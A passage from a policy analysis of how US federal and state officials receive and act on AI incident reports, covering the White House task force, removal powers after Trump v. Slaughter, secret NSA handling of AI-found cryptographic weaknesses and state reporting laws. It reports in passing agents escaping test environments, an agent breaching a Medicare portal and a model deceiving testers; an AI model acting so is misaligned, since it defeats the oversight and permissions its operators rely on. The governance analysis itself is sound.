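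However, like California's law, the guidance would probably not cover a power grab by a developer's leaders, because a model that follows an executive's instructions takes no "uninstructed" actions. If the executive removed the safeguards, the model would not have compromised its operator's controls either. The guidance also concerns training and evaluation, but the executive might be using a finished model. Tamper-resistant logs could still make it harder for the executive to hide what happened, but a company could decline to keep them.

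### Leniency for companies that report

The task force changed its approach at a White House meeting on November 12, when its officials recommended that federal agencies limit companies' regulatory liability for cyber incidents for the next 12 months, and possibly longer, to encourage AI developers to report. The White House does not appear to have published the recommendation. *White House Urges Easing Liability to Encourage AI Disclosure* (Eastland, 2026) relies for its account on an unnamed administration official, who said that existing standards for regulatory action might be outdated and might discourage companies from sharing information.

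There is a good argument for some leniency. A candid report records what failed, when the company found out and what its engineers knew. Hoefer points out that this information is as useful to a plaintiff or prosecutor as to someone trying to prevent the next incident. GovAI recommends finding ways to encourage early and candid reports.

The recommendation offers only limited protection, because it comes from a body with no legal authority and agencies may ignore it. Even an agency that followed it could not stop a state attorney general or a private plaintiff from suing. A company that reported in month 11 might also reasonably doubt whether the recommendation would still protect it in month 13.

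Informal leniency would also make favoritism easier to hide, because outsiders would see only that an agency took no action. A published rule would be safer. It could protect any company that reported within a fixed time but exclude deliberate misconduct by executives. Without that exclusion, a chief executive could gain immunity for a scheme by describing it to a sympathetic official.

### What outside auditors would add

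The government may also learn more through the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump signed on September 29 with the leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia. Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that the one-page document calls for "four layers of controls and auditing," including outside evaluators and independent board oversight. Trump called it "morally binding," but it carries no penalties. Microsoft and Amazon attended the signing but declined to join.

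The accord had no timetable until December, when Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that six companies had agreed to hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by January 31, 2027.

An auditor with deep access could discover a model that a company had left out of its reports, which would help with the second of the five conditions, truthful reporting. But the government might not hear about it, because the accord as Basu describes it amounts to self-policing, and an auditor would naturally report to the company that hired it. The January standards would do more for notification if they required auditors to tell an official directly when they found a material omission.

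Daws (2026) writes in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* that Clayton may also let the industry set up its own body for safety and security standards. Such a body could bring technical knowledge that officials lack. But if it also screened incident reports before they reached the government, companies would be judging one another's reports, and a company that was lenient would have reason to expect leniency in return.

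### Recipients as customers

All four leaders of the task force have other dealings with the companies or their products.

| Official | Main job | Other dealings with AI developers |
|---|---|---|
| Jay Clayton | Director of national intelligence | Oversees intelligence agencies that use frontier models, and works with the accord's signatories on industry standards |
| Andrew Ferguson | FTC chairman | Is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that escaped their test environments |
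| Emil Michael | Pentagon under secretary for research and engineering | Works for a major buyer of frontier models, and wrote the memo justifying Anthropic's designation as a supply-chain risk |
| Scott Kupor | Federal personnel director | Helps protect government systems from AI-powered attacks |

The Pentagon's 2025 agreements with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI were worth up to $200 million each, which is small for companies of this size. Basu mentions reports that OpenAI was seeking at least $30 billion in new funding, 150 times the maximum value of its Pentagon agreement. A developer would probably not hide a serious incident just to keep one such contract.

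The money may matter less than the Pentagon's dependence on the product. Once commanders and analysts rely on a model, pausing it disrupts their work. If OpenAI reported that a model in military use had deceived its testers, Michael would have to weigh the public's interest in a pause against his department's interest in continuing, and nobody outside the government would know how he had decided. If Anthropic reported the same thing, the report would come from a company he had described in an official memo as increasingly hostile. The first conflict would push him toward leniency and the second toward severity. There is no public evidence that either has affected his handling of a report.

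Intelligence agencies have a similar conflict of interest. The NSA helped write the incident guidance, and companies can send it reports through the guidance's channels. According to Emergent, the agency also tests new models before release under Trump's voluntary framework. The NSA reportedly uses Anthropic's Mythos model, so it may want the hacking abilities that companies warn it about.

The Commerce Department has a different interest because it promotes American business as well as testing AI. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick attended the November meeting. Eastland reports that he was then under intense scrutiny over the administration's close relationship with Jensen Huang, whom Nvidia had just removed as chief executive. That scrutiny is not evidence of favoritism, but an official who promotes an industry has a reason to describe its incidents as minor. So does a president who, in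 Basu's account, increasingly treats American AI dominance as central to his legacy.

Michael also vowed in an interview to use a range of executive powers, including export controls, if AI companies did not cooperate with the government, according to The Information's *Pentagon's Emil Michael Vows Export Controls if AI Labs Don't Cooperate*. This threat affects how companies will see his system. Export controls could restrict a developer's sales abroad, which could cost a leading lab far more than losing a Pentagon contract.

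A credible threat can make a reporting system work. Companies have little reason to report when the penalty is California's fine of at most $1 million, and much more when they could lose foreign customers. But "cooperate" could mean reporting incidents promptly or accepting the Pentagon's contract terms. A company that had quarreled with Michael over one could not be sure that he would keep it separate from the other. A law could fix this by listing the penalties for late or false reports and barring the recipient from using a report in procurement decisions.

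### The case for these recipients

Critics of this arrangement need to explain who else could do the job. An incident report may describe a working method of attack or a weakness in a company's defenses. Clayton's and Michael's agencies have secure facilities, cleared staff, and long experience handling information that would help a foreign government. A new civilian office would need time to acquire all of this.

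They also have much of the relevant expertise. NSA staff can judge whether a model's hacking ability is new, and Clayton can compare an American company's report with what spies have learned about Chinese models. A state office that receives a single report cannot do this. Expertise in managing AI incidents is scarcer throughout the government. In May 2026, a NIST presentation, *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026), was still outlining what the problem involved. It quoted the administration's AI Action Plan, which called for adding AI to the government's existing incident response plans.

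Of the task force's advantages, the October events best illustrate its speed. It issued its demand within days of Anthropic's disclosure and assigned the reporting system at its first meeting, and detailed guidance appeared a day later. The Commerce Department took about 11 months to propose regular reports under Biden's 2023 order and never finalized the proposal. If an escaped model were attacking hospitals, a few officials who could call the president would be much more useful than an office that publishes an annual summary.

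A customer's interests can also match the public's. The Pentagon does not want a model that ignores instructions or conceals its mistakes, so Michael has good reasons to take malfunctions seriously. A buyer may read accident reports more closely than a neutral office would.

These points make a strong case for giving security agencies the reports quickly, but a weaker one for letting them decide alone what to do. Their interests as buyers diverge most from the public's when a model works perfectly and the danger lies in what someone wants to do with it. NIST and CISA already receive information through the guidance's channels, and neither buys models for war or spying on nearly the scale of the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies. If NIST and CISA received every report at the same time as Michael, an official who wanted to ignore one would at least know that others had read it.

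### Who can dismiss the recipients

A regulator is independent if it can act on evidence without approval from people who would prefer that it did not. Its funding, staff and other duties all affect its independence, but the most basic test is who can dismiss its leaders.

The president can dismiss all four leaders of the task force, three of whom (Clayton, Michael and Kupor) never had legal protection from dismissal. The task force has no budget, so it presumably relies on staff from its leaders' agencies. Trump could also dissolve it as easily as he created it.

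The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal AI testing center, is only loosely independent. It is part of NIST, a Commerce Department agency, so its director answers to a secretary whom the president can replace. Many of its technical staff probably have civil service protections, which would make it harder to fire someone for an unwelcome test result. Those protections are less certain after the Supreme Court's 2026 ruling on the president's power to dismiss officials. Law professor Gillian Metzger told the ABA Journal it was notable that the ruling made no exception for them, although other precedents support them.

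That ruling concerned Ferguson's agency, the FTC. Congress gave the FTC five commissioners who served seven-year terms, and allowed the president to remove them only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office." In March 2025 Trump fired the two Democratic commissioners, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, without alleging any of these. He told them that their continued service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities, and Slaughter sued.

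On June 29, 2026, the U.S. Supreme Court ruled six to three in *Trump v. Slaughter* that the restriction on firing FTC commissioners was unconstitutional. Chief Justice John Roberts reasoned that the Constitution gives all executive power to one president, who must be able to remove at will the officials who exercise it for him. The court considered the FTC's work plainly executive because the agency writes binding rules, investigates businesses and sues them. It overruled what remained of *Humphrey's Executor*, a 1935 decision that had upheld the same restriction.

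Roberts also argued on practical grounds that voters can hold a president responsible for what his officials do, whereas an official he cannot remove may become more obedient to Congress. This is a fair point about a regulator captured by the industry it oversees, because voters could punish a president who left its leaders in place. It is much weaker when a report concerns something the president himself wants to do with AI, because only he can discipline the official who receives it.

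MacCarthy (2026), in *The Supreme Court's Decision in Trump v. Slaughter is Misguided*, expects the ruling to bring only a relatively minor increase in executive power. Presidents already chose the FTC's chair and filled its vacancies, and Ferguson was the only one of the task force's four leaders to lose any protection from removal. But the fired commissioners were the FTC's last Democrats. With protection from removal, a commissioner from the other party could have read the files on OpenAI and Anthropic and, even without a majority, objected publicly if the agency had dropped one case for no good reason.

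### Could Congress insulate an AI regulator?

Congress probably can't create an AI regulator with the independence from the president that the FTC used to have. An agency that required reports, wrote binding rules and sued companies would be exercising executive power, so the president could fire its leaders at will. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) says the *Slaughter* decision likely covers most commissions that do this kind of work.

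The Federal Reserve is the main exception. In *Trump v. Cook*, decided five to four on the same day, the court let Fed governor Lisa Cook keep her post while she challenged Trump's attempt to remove her. It traced the Fed's independence to the early national banks and to the principle that politics should not interfere with monetary policy. Paul, Weiss' *Supreme Court Overrules Humphrey's Executor But Preserves the Fed's Independence* notes that the boundaries of this exception are unclear. Congress could argue that political interference with AI oversight would be just as dangerous, but the court relied heavily on history, and an AI regulator has no eighteenth-century predecessor.

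The Congressional Research Service lists several remaining options. The Senate can refuse to confirm a nominee. Congress can require a minimum number of members to be present, or a supermajority vote, before a commission acts. On a commission split three to two between the parties, for instance, a four-vote rule would mean the president's side needed support from at least one member of the other party.

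These safeguards would protect a developer from a hostile regulator. A four-vote rule, for example, would make it harder to punish a company for criticizing the president. But they wouldn't stop a regulator from ignoring a report, because every added requirement makes inaction easier. A president who wanted to protect a friendly developer could also fire enough members to leave the commission without the quorum it needs to act.

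Above the Law's *How to Slaughter Slaughter* (2026) suggests that Congress use its control of spending to deter firings, through a law that would end all funding for an agency if the president fired more than six people from it. The column presents this as an undeveloped idea. The obvious flaw is that the law would restrain only a president who valued the agency, since one who wanted to be rid of an AI regulator could do so by firing a seventh person.

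Congress might have more success protecting a lower-ranking official from removal. In *Slaughter*, the Supreme Court did not directly decide whether Congress can protect "inferior officers," who work under a department head. In two earlier cases, it allowed limits on removing such officers when a department head had appointed them. Congress could have the Commerce Secretary appoint a chief of AI incident review who could be removed only for misconduct. *Slaughter* makes it doubtful that this protection would survive a challenge, and the chief's superiors would still decide what to do with the findings.

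The court also left open the status of specialized courts outside the ordinary judiciary, such as the Tax Court. The Regulatory Review's *Preserving the Adjudicative Capacity of Non-Article III Tribunals* (2026) discusses whether these courts can remain independent. Even if they can, an AI tribunal could decide only the cases that somebody brought to it, and a developer and an official who agreed to ignore an incident would not bring one.

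Procedural rules look more promising than protections for officials. The Congressional Research Service notes that the Supreme Court has never questioned Congress's power to set general procedures for agencies. A statute could require the recipient to acknowledge every report, assess it within 30 days, write down its reasons for acting or not acting, and keep the file. The president could still replace the officials involved, and they might still give bad reasons, but the file would include a record of any decision not to act, with a name and a date.

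## Cryptographic weaknesses reported in secret to Washington

A written record restrains an official only if someone outside the agency may eventually read it, but some reports describe things too dangerous to publish. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI gave the US government such reports about weaknesses their unreleased models had found in cryptography, the mathematics that keeps messages, bank transfers and state secrets private. The recipients included the NSA, which protects American networks and also breaks foreign codes.

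### What the companies and agencies said

In a joint statement on December 5, Anthropic and OpenAI reported that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic, 2026). The companies said they had promptly told the government and consulted it closely on "what to disclose and when." They saw no immediate threat to the public, and said the findings did not affect the newer American standards for post-quantum cryptography, which is meant to withstand future quantum computers. Both had restricted access to the findings and would not publish their methods or the exact dates of discovery. They also moved up their switch to the new standards by several years, to the first half of 2027.

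Three days earlier, the NSA had confirmed in a public statement with two other federal offices that companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptography currently in use," but saw no "immediate and widespread threat" to it. In a separate release the same day, the agency told operators of the most sensitive government networks to "immediately accelerate" their switch, according to *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026). *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) quotes that release, which described the discoveries and quantum computing together as a "significant threat."

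The two messages are compatible, since a weakness that nobody can exploit today may still take years to remove. But they caused confusion. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that even cybersecurity experts struggled to judge how serious the problem was. Bitcoin plunged, and a US official felt the need to say that bank accounts were not being drained.

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, which the NSA had briefed, gave a plainer assessment. *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the center's chief technical officer, Ollie Whitehouse, called the discovery new and valid and saw no immediate threat. This is the closest thing to outside confirmation, but the center belongs to GCHQ, an intelligence agency that also breaks codes.

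Reporters then described what the official statements had left out. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that in the summer, Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google privately told the NSA and the federal AI testing center that they were making unexpectedly fast progress on the mathematics behind encryption. The companies had not cracked encryption but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. The administration asked them to pause. *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026) summarizes a *New York Times* account that the NSA also wanted any further work confined to a small team that coordinated closely with the agency.

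VandeHei was not sure that every company complied. Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), a Reuters story based on two unnamed sources, reported that all three had. One source said Anthropic had been on hold since October, and both said Google's research had stopped in November. The companies' joint statement did not mention a pause, and the NSA did not respond to Reuters' questions about it.

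### A warning that is also an opportunity

Most of the conditions for restraint held in this case. The companies reported their findings although no law clearly required it, and they did so early enough for officials to act. The NSA understood the findings; VandeHei considers it the only federal agency with the skills and staff to test top models and handle an encryption crisis. It also got at least some companies to pause without a formal order. The fifth condition, what the recipient wanted, remains uncertain.

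A report about an escaped model contains little that an intelligence agency would want to keep to itself, but a report about weak cryptography describes the kind of flaw that the NSA employs mathematicians to find. The defensive response is to repair the weakness everywhere, including in the systems of foreign governments that use the same cryptography. An agency that wanted to read those governments' messages would prefer them to keep using the weak cryptography.

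The NSA's reported actions are mostly consistent with either protecting security or preserving its own advantage. Asking labs to stop producing these findings would leave less for spies to steal, and VandeHei reports that intelligence officials feared such theft by China. The same request would also mean that fewer outside researchers find the weakness and press for repairs. An agency with either aim would want a small team and few published details.

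The public warning is the best evidence that the NSA acted defensively. It encouraged everyone, including the agency's targets, to abandon the affected cryptography, and VandeHei reports that it came sooner than the companies had expected. This evidence is not conclusive, because foreign governments may take years to switch and new encryption cannot protect messages already intercepted and stored. The NSA itself warned in its release that adversaries were collecting encrypted information to read later. But there is no public evidence that the NSA has exploited the weaknesses, or that the companies helped it do so.

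In *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, Christopher Soghoian (2026), an independent cybersecurity expert, asks whether the agency already knew. He argues that if it did, an earlier warning could have spared everyone a rushed and expensive migration, but he stresses that only people with access to classified information can answer the question. He recalls the Heartbleed bug of 2014, which exposed passwords and keys on servers across the internet. Bloomberg reported, citing two anonymous sources, that the NSA had known of the bug for at least two years and used it. The NSA denied this, and outsiders had no way to check.

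### The Vulnerabilities Equities Process

Under the US government's Vulnerabilities Equities Process, officials who learn of a previously unknown flaw in a product decide whether to tell the manufacturer or keep it secret for use in spying, police work or military operations. "Equities" is government jargon for the interests at stake. According to Healey's *The U.S. Government and Zero-Day Vulnerabilities*, President Barack Obama made disclosure the default in January 2014, so an agency that wants to keep a flaw secret must argue its case to a review board.

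The first Trump administration published the board's rules in a charter in November 2017. The board's members come from the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, and from the CIA, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, the White House budget office, and the departments of Justice, State, Treasury, Homeland Security, Energy and Commerce. The NSA runs the secretariat. The board tries to reach consensus and votes if it can't, and an agency that disagrees can contest the result. Every year, the board reconsiders each flaw it keeps secret.

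The charter's criteria fall into four groups. Members consider the danger to users, including how widely people use the product, how likely attackers are to find the flaw and whether a repair would work. They weigh this against the flaw's value for intelligence, law enforcement and military operations, and ask whether officials could get the same results another way. The last two groups cover how the government's relations with industry and with other countries would change if its knowledge of the flaw came out.

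Few figures are public. The NSA said in 2015 that it had disclosed more than 91% of the flaws that went through its internal review. The first official count for the whole government, released in 2025, listed 39 flaws disclosed during 2023, 10 of which had gone before the review board in earlier years. It did not include the number withheld. Neither figure measures how dangerous the withheld flaws were. An agency that disclosed 91 of every 100 flaws could have kept the nine most useful for breaking into foreign networks, and those might also be the nine most dangerous to everyone else.

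Keeping flaws secret has caused serious harm. In 2016 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers began leaking hacking tools widely attributed to the NSA. Healey concluded that the agency almost certainly should have told Cisco, Juniper and Fortinet about the flaws these tools exploited in their products. A later leak exposed a Windows flaw that attackers used in the 2017 WannaCry attacks. New America's *Assessing the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, Three Years After the VEP Charter* notes that these attacks shut down networks in Britain's National Health Service.

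The process may not apply to the 2026 findings. Soghoian thinks it probably excludes attacks on the mathematics of cryptography, as opposed to faults in a particular product. *holes in math* (2016), a blog post written before the charter, complained that officials reviewed individual bugs but ignored mathematical advances, which can be far more powerful.

The charter also lets agreements with outside partners limit what the government discloses, so promising a company confidentiality might keep its finding out of the ordinary review. In a Harvard report covered by The Intercept's *ex white house officials criticize vague rules around disclosure of hacking tools* (2016), former officials Ari Schwartz and Rob Knake wanted to ban nondisclosure agreements when the government buys a hacking tool. They also doubted that the NSA could be neutral, given its two missions.

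More fundamentally, the process is designed for secrets that the government controls, but Anthropic and OpenAI found these weaknesses themselves. The government could keep them secret only if the companies did too, and the charter has no procedure for negotiating that. Neither the companies nor the government has said publicly whether the board reviewed the findings. *After the Flood* (Jason Healey and Michael Daniel, 2026) had argued in September that AI would uncover so many flaws that the process needed to change. Daniel had overseen the process as Obama's cybersecurity coordinator.

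### Slowing the research

The NSA is considering tighter control of such research. According to Geo News, its proposals include security clearances for AI industry workers who do sensitive cryptographic work, limits on commercial users' ability to find weaknesses using AI, and a "first look" for the agency at any significant code-breaking result. The NSA has shared the proposals with companies, but Reuters could not establish whether they would be binding or who would enforce them. If binding, the "first look" would be a duty to notify an agency with an unusually strong interest in the results.

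Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called code-breaking research a "huge national security issue" and said the government was right to decide "who sees what when." There is a reasonable case for this, since a stolen finding could do enormous damage and a private company should not decide alone how much of the world's communications to put at risk.

Shafi Goldwasser, a cryptographer who won the Turing Award, argued that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. Anthropic and OpenAI cited her argument in their joint statement and defended testing models for cryptographic ability, saying that early discovery gives defenders time to act. The two companies had reportedly paused much of this research themselves before issuing the statement.

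Goldwasser's argument is strong against a long halt, because the weaknesses exist whether or not an American lab looks for them. It is weaker against a short pause to improve security, since an adversary who stole the results would not need to discover the weaknesses. One of Reuters' sources said the pause had delayed Anthropic by nearly two months, and noted estimates that Chinese models were only 90 days behind American ones. If a rival lab worked on the same problems throughout, a 60-day pause would use up about two-thirds of that lead. The comparison is rough because the 90 days refers to models' general abilities.

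Soghoian told Reuters that the NSA's effort was doomed because foreign companies would do the work that Americans could not. The last comparable American restrictions, on the use and export of encryption programs in the 1990s, failed. The proposed clearances would also leave fewer people inside a company who could notice an improper arrangement with the agency. One source said that some foreign cryptographers might lose access to their own work if officials classified it.

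### Who may read a report

Formal reporting laws would also keep most information of this kind secret. SB 53's definition of an incident does not clearly cover a discovery that has not yet harmed anyone, but the law's secrecy rules show how California would treat a dangerous report that did qualify.

| Law | What officials can or must withhold | What the public may learn |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Incident reports and internal-use summaries, which are exempt from the public records law | An annual summary of incidents from 2027, with the data combined and company names removed |
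| US Freedom of Information Act | Classified material, trade secrets and confidential business information | Whatever remains, if someone requests it |
| EU AI Act, Article 78 | Trade secrets, source code, and information that could harm inspections or national security | No guaranteed access to individual reports under this article |

California's annual summary must also leave out anything that would compromise trade secrets, a developer's cybersecurity, public safety or national security. Because the summary covers only a handful of large developers, the state will struggle to publish much detail without revealing which company had the incident.

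In 2019, the Supreme Court made it easier for federal agencies to withhold business information. It held that information can count as confidential if a company customarily keeps it private and gives it to the government under an assurance of privacy, even if disclosure would cause no substantial competitive harm. For classified matters, an agency may refuse even to confirm that it has a relevant record, so a person who asked the NSA for a developer's report might never find out whether one existed.

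The European article places more duties on the officials who hold the information. They may request only what is strictly necessary to assess risks and do their work under the act, and they must protect it against theft and delete it once they no longer need it. Deletion leaves less for a hacker to steal, but it could destroy evidence that an investigator would later need to determine whether officials had ignored a warning.

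### Candor and collusion

Developers have good reasons to insist on secrecy. Officials had already cited Anthropic's candid remarks against it in court, and no company would describe a method of attack if a competitor could obtain it through a records request. Publication could also let attackers use the method long before defenders had replaced the affected systems. Without secrecy, officials might have received a vague warning or none at all.

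*The Pitfalls of “Security by Obscurity”* (2025) describes a broad consensus among computer security specialists that hiding how a system works does not protect it adequately and that transparency often protects it better. That principle mainly concerns system design, so it does not require anyone to publish a new method of attack immediately. But secrecy also harms defenders. Soghoian notes that NIST, which sets civilian cryptography standards, waited until late on December 3 to post a short statement that named no affected algorithms. Organizations had to rely on rumor and informed guesses to decide what to replace first.

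An honest exchange and a collusive one look much the same from outside. In both, executives meet officials privately, few people see the findings, and the parties agree on what to tell the public. The experts who know the details are best able to recognize an improper bargain, but as Soghoian understands it, they are sworn to secrecy and could lose access to further information if they spoke.

The secrecy extends beyond cryptography. VandeHei reports that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knew and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several. He compared this to "a secret regulatory regime." He could not fully explain why officials kept it quiet, but he considered the cooperation on encryption smart and proactive. In August, Defense One had reported on safety measures that the government had agreed on with AI companies but not disclosed, and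 lawmakers complained. Undisclosed measures may be sensible, but if officials blocked one company's model and approved a rival's with the same faults, outsiders could not compare the two decisions.

### Partial remedies

Officials could disclose that a report exists without publishing its contents. The government did roughly this on December 2, and within days reporters had uncovered the requested pause and the proposed restrictions. The announcement also added to existing speculation, although a routine register of reports would probably cause less alarm than a sudden warning. The register could list the date, the company, the receiving office and a broad category, such as "cybersecurity capability." Even these details could help an adversary by showing that there was something to look for, so officials would have to delay some entries.

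**Counts by type** are safer but much less informative. The count of 39 disclosed flaws is hard to interpret because nobody outside the government knows how many officials withheld. For AI reports, useful counts would include how many were received, how many led to action, and how many were still unresolved after six months. A regulator that received 20 serious reports and acted on none would have to explain why, though the reason might be innocent. Counts would not reveal one corrupt decision among 20 sound ones.

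Delayed release would let outsiders judge the officials' decision. A law could require officials to publish a report and their response to it after a fixed period, unless an independent reviewer extended that period. The period would have to be long for a cryptographic weakness, because old equipment often stays in use for years after a new standard appears. Without a reviewer, officials could keep extending the secrecy, as they do with many invention secrecy orders. The prospect of release might influence an official with a career to protect, but it might not much worry a chief executive who plans to seize power years before the release date.

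An inspector general, who investigates an agency from within, can examine classified files without publishing them. The NSA has had a Senate-confirmed inspector general since 2018, under a law passed in 2014. If companies had to keep sealed copies of their reports, the inspector general could compare them with the agency's files and question the people who decided how to respond. Of these remedies, only this one could expose collusion while the weakness was still dangerous.

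Oversight by an inspector general would still depend on the inspector's independence from the president, who dismissed about 17 inspectors general on one night in January 2025. The inspector also could not easily discover a finding that a company had described to an official only in conversation. Some proposals would also send reports to selected legislators, so that no single branch of government controlled the secret.

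## State reporting laws and the federal effort to override them

If federal officials ignored a report because they wanted the capability it described, state officials with the same report might still act on it. A president can dismiss every leader of the White House task force, but not the governor of New York or the attorney general of Illinois. State officials answer to their own voters and can sue in their own courts.

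In the worked example of the five conditions, a colluding recipient cut the chance of action to about 1%. Suppose a state office also received the report, with a 40% chance of understanding it, a 30% chance of having the power to act and a 70% chance of wanting to. If the two governments decided independently, the chance that at least one acted would rise to about 6%. If the state's chance of having enough power were 70%, that figure would be about 12%. These numbers are only illustrative, but they suggest that even a weak state recipient is worth having when the federal one is compromised.

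### Three laws with one definition

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 would have barred some risky model releases and required companies to report incidents publicly, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). Lawmakers later replaced that text with one modeled closely on SB 53, which keeps incident reports confidential. LegiPlex (2026), a bill-tracking service, dates the replacement to March 27, 2026. Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois's law on July 6, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026).

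New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* differ from SB 53 mainly in their deadlines, recipients and penalties.

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A critical safety incident | Same definition | Same definition |
| Deadline | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after the developer determines, or has good reason to believe, that an incident occurred | 72 hours after the developer has good reason to believe that an incident occurred |
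| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | The emergency management agency and the attorney general |
| Enforcer | Attorney general | Attorney general | Attorney general |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one | Same as New York |
| Start | January 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027 (safety frameworks and audits from 2028) |
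| First summary of incidents | January 2027 | January 2028 | January 2029 |

The Hugging Face breach would probably have gone unreported in all three states, despite the additional recipients, because the states share a definition that doesn't appear to require anyone to report it.

The shorter deadlines in New York and Illinois are an improvement because a developer can't wait until it has finished investigating to report an incident. OpenAI waited that long after its agent breached the Australian Medicare portal.

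Illinois also has the best protection against a single official suppressing a report. Its law requires both the attorney general and the emergency agency to review what developers send, and voters elect the attorney general separately from the governor. A governor who wanted to shield a company would therefore need the attorney general's cooperation.

From 2028, Illinois will require large developers to hire an independent auditor every year. The auditor must check compliance with the part of the law that covers safety frameworks, internal-use summaries and misleading statements. Incident reporting is in a different part, so the auditor has no clear duty to find out whether a developer hid an incident. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) points out that the developer pays the auditor and that the law gives Illinois no explicit power to write detailed audit rules. He expects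 auditors to compete to cause their clients the least trouble.

New York's office can write rules, and it will charge developers for its operating costs, which should make its budget less dependent on state politics. Matias and Zhang (2026), of Cornell's Citizens and Technology Lab, still doubt that the state can monitor AI risks effectively. In *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, they argue that a threshold based on training compute misses efficient models and the agents people build with them. In June, University of Toronto researchers showed that publicly available models running on local machines could power a computer worm that adapts as it spreads. Matias and Zhang also want strong standards for documenting conflicts of interest, which the act does not set for the officials who read the reports.

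### Attempts to override the states

Preemption, the overriding of state law by federal law, usually requires an act of Congress. In 2025 Republicans tried to pass a moratorium on state AI laws. Bullock says it would have replaced those laws with essentially nothing. Senator Ted Cruz offered an exception for laws protecting children and online privacy, but in July the Senate voted 99–1 to remove the moratorium from a larger bill, according to DC Journal's *AI Regulatory Governance in 2026*. That fall, House Republicans considered attaching a similar measure to the annual defense bill but decided against it.

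Republican Senator Marsha Blackburn's objection to overriding state laws still applies. She said Congress had proven that it could not legislate on emerging technology and should not block state laws protecting children before passing its own, according to the Cato Institute's *States Remain AI Regulatory Leader*.

In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order creating an AI Litigation Task Force to challenge state AI laws in court, according to Legis1's *Senate Commerce Panel Pitches AI as Economic Engine, Not Existential Threat* (2026). The order cannot repeal a state law, so federal lawyers have to persuade a judge that the law conflicts with a federal one or violates the Constitution, for instance by burdening interstate commerce too heavily. The commerce argument became harder to make in 2023, when the Supreme Court upheld California's rules for pork sold in the state, even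 though farmers elsewhere raise nearly all of it.

Congress considered several more bills in 2026.

- **June:** Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. It combined federal reporting duties with a pause on some state laws, as described in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).
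- **July:** Senator Mark Warner introduced a bill to set up a framework for testing frontier models before deployment. Incident reporting under it would be voluntary, according to Tech Policy Press' *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026).
- **September:** Senate negotiators drafted a bill that would make AI companies take reasonable care to prevent harm, let the federal government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws (Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, describes the draft). Merken and Scarcella add that under one Senate proposal, the Commerce Secretary could demand evidence of a company's precautions.

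These bills could fail over disputes unrelated to frontier models. When the White House published its own legislative framework in March, Republicans disagreed about children's online safety, copyright and data centers, according to Axios' *White House AI rollout exposes widening rift* (2026). Semafor's *AI lobbying intensifies around unlikely deal* says it is hard to imagine Congress agreeing on a bill in 2026. California's law remains in force, and the New York and Illinois duties will begin on January 1 unless Congress or a court intervenes.

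### What the Great American AI Act would trade

The Obernolte-Trahan draft is the most detailed federal alternative to the state laws. It would require the leading developers to publish safety frameworks, undergo independent audits twice a year and report critical incidents to federal regulators. Penalties could reach $1 million per violation per day, according to Tech Policy Press' *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026). A developer that hid one incident for 60 days could therefore owe up to $60 million, compared with $1 million in California.

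The main recipient would be the federal AI testing center. The center would leave NIST, receive $100 million a year, and gain the power to write rules and license auditors. Bullock calls the draft the best federal framework yet proposed, but he faults it for protecting only whistleblowers who report a violation of federal law, since a company could create a serious danger without breaking federal law. He also finds it unclear what would happen if an auditor judged a company's safeguards inadequate.

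In return, for three years states could not enforce laws "specifically regulating" the development of AI models. They could still enforce laws on the use of AI and general laws, such as those on privacy and civil rights. Bullock opposes the draft in its current form because he thinks courts would probably apply the ban to more than the three frontier laws. He would accept a direct swap of the state audit, transparency and incident laws for stronger federal versions.

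That swap makes sense if the worry is accidents, but it makes less sense if federal officials might misuse the technology themselves, because the reports would go only to people the president can probably dismiss. Bullock himself notes that the draft depends on the Commerce Department's willingness, and its secretary, Howard Lutnick, has generally been skeptical of AI safety concerns.

The draft also defines development as what a developer does with a model before deployment, including testing it. States could therefore lose oversight of unreleased models while keeping some authority over released ones. A model that a chief executive kept inside the company might stay exempt from state frontier laws for the full three years.

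Congress could set a national minimum for reporting without overriding state reporting laws, and let states keep receiving copies of the reports. This would preserve most of the draft's benefits.

### Fifty sets of rules

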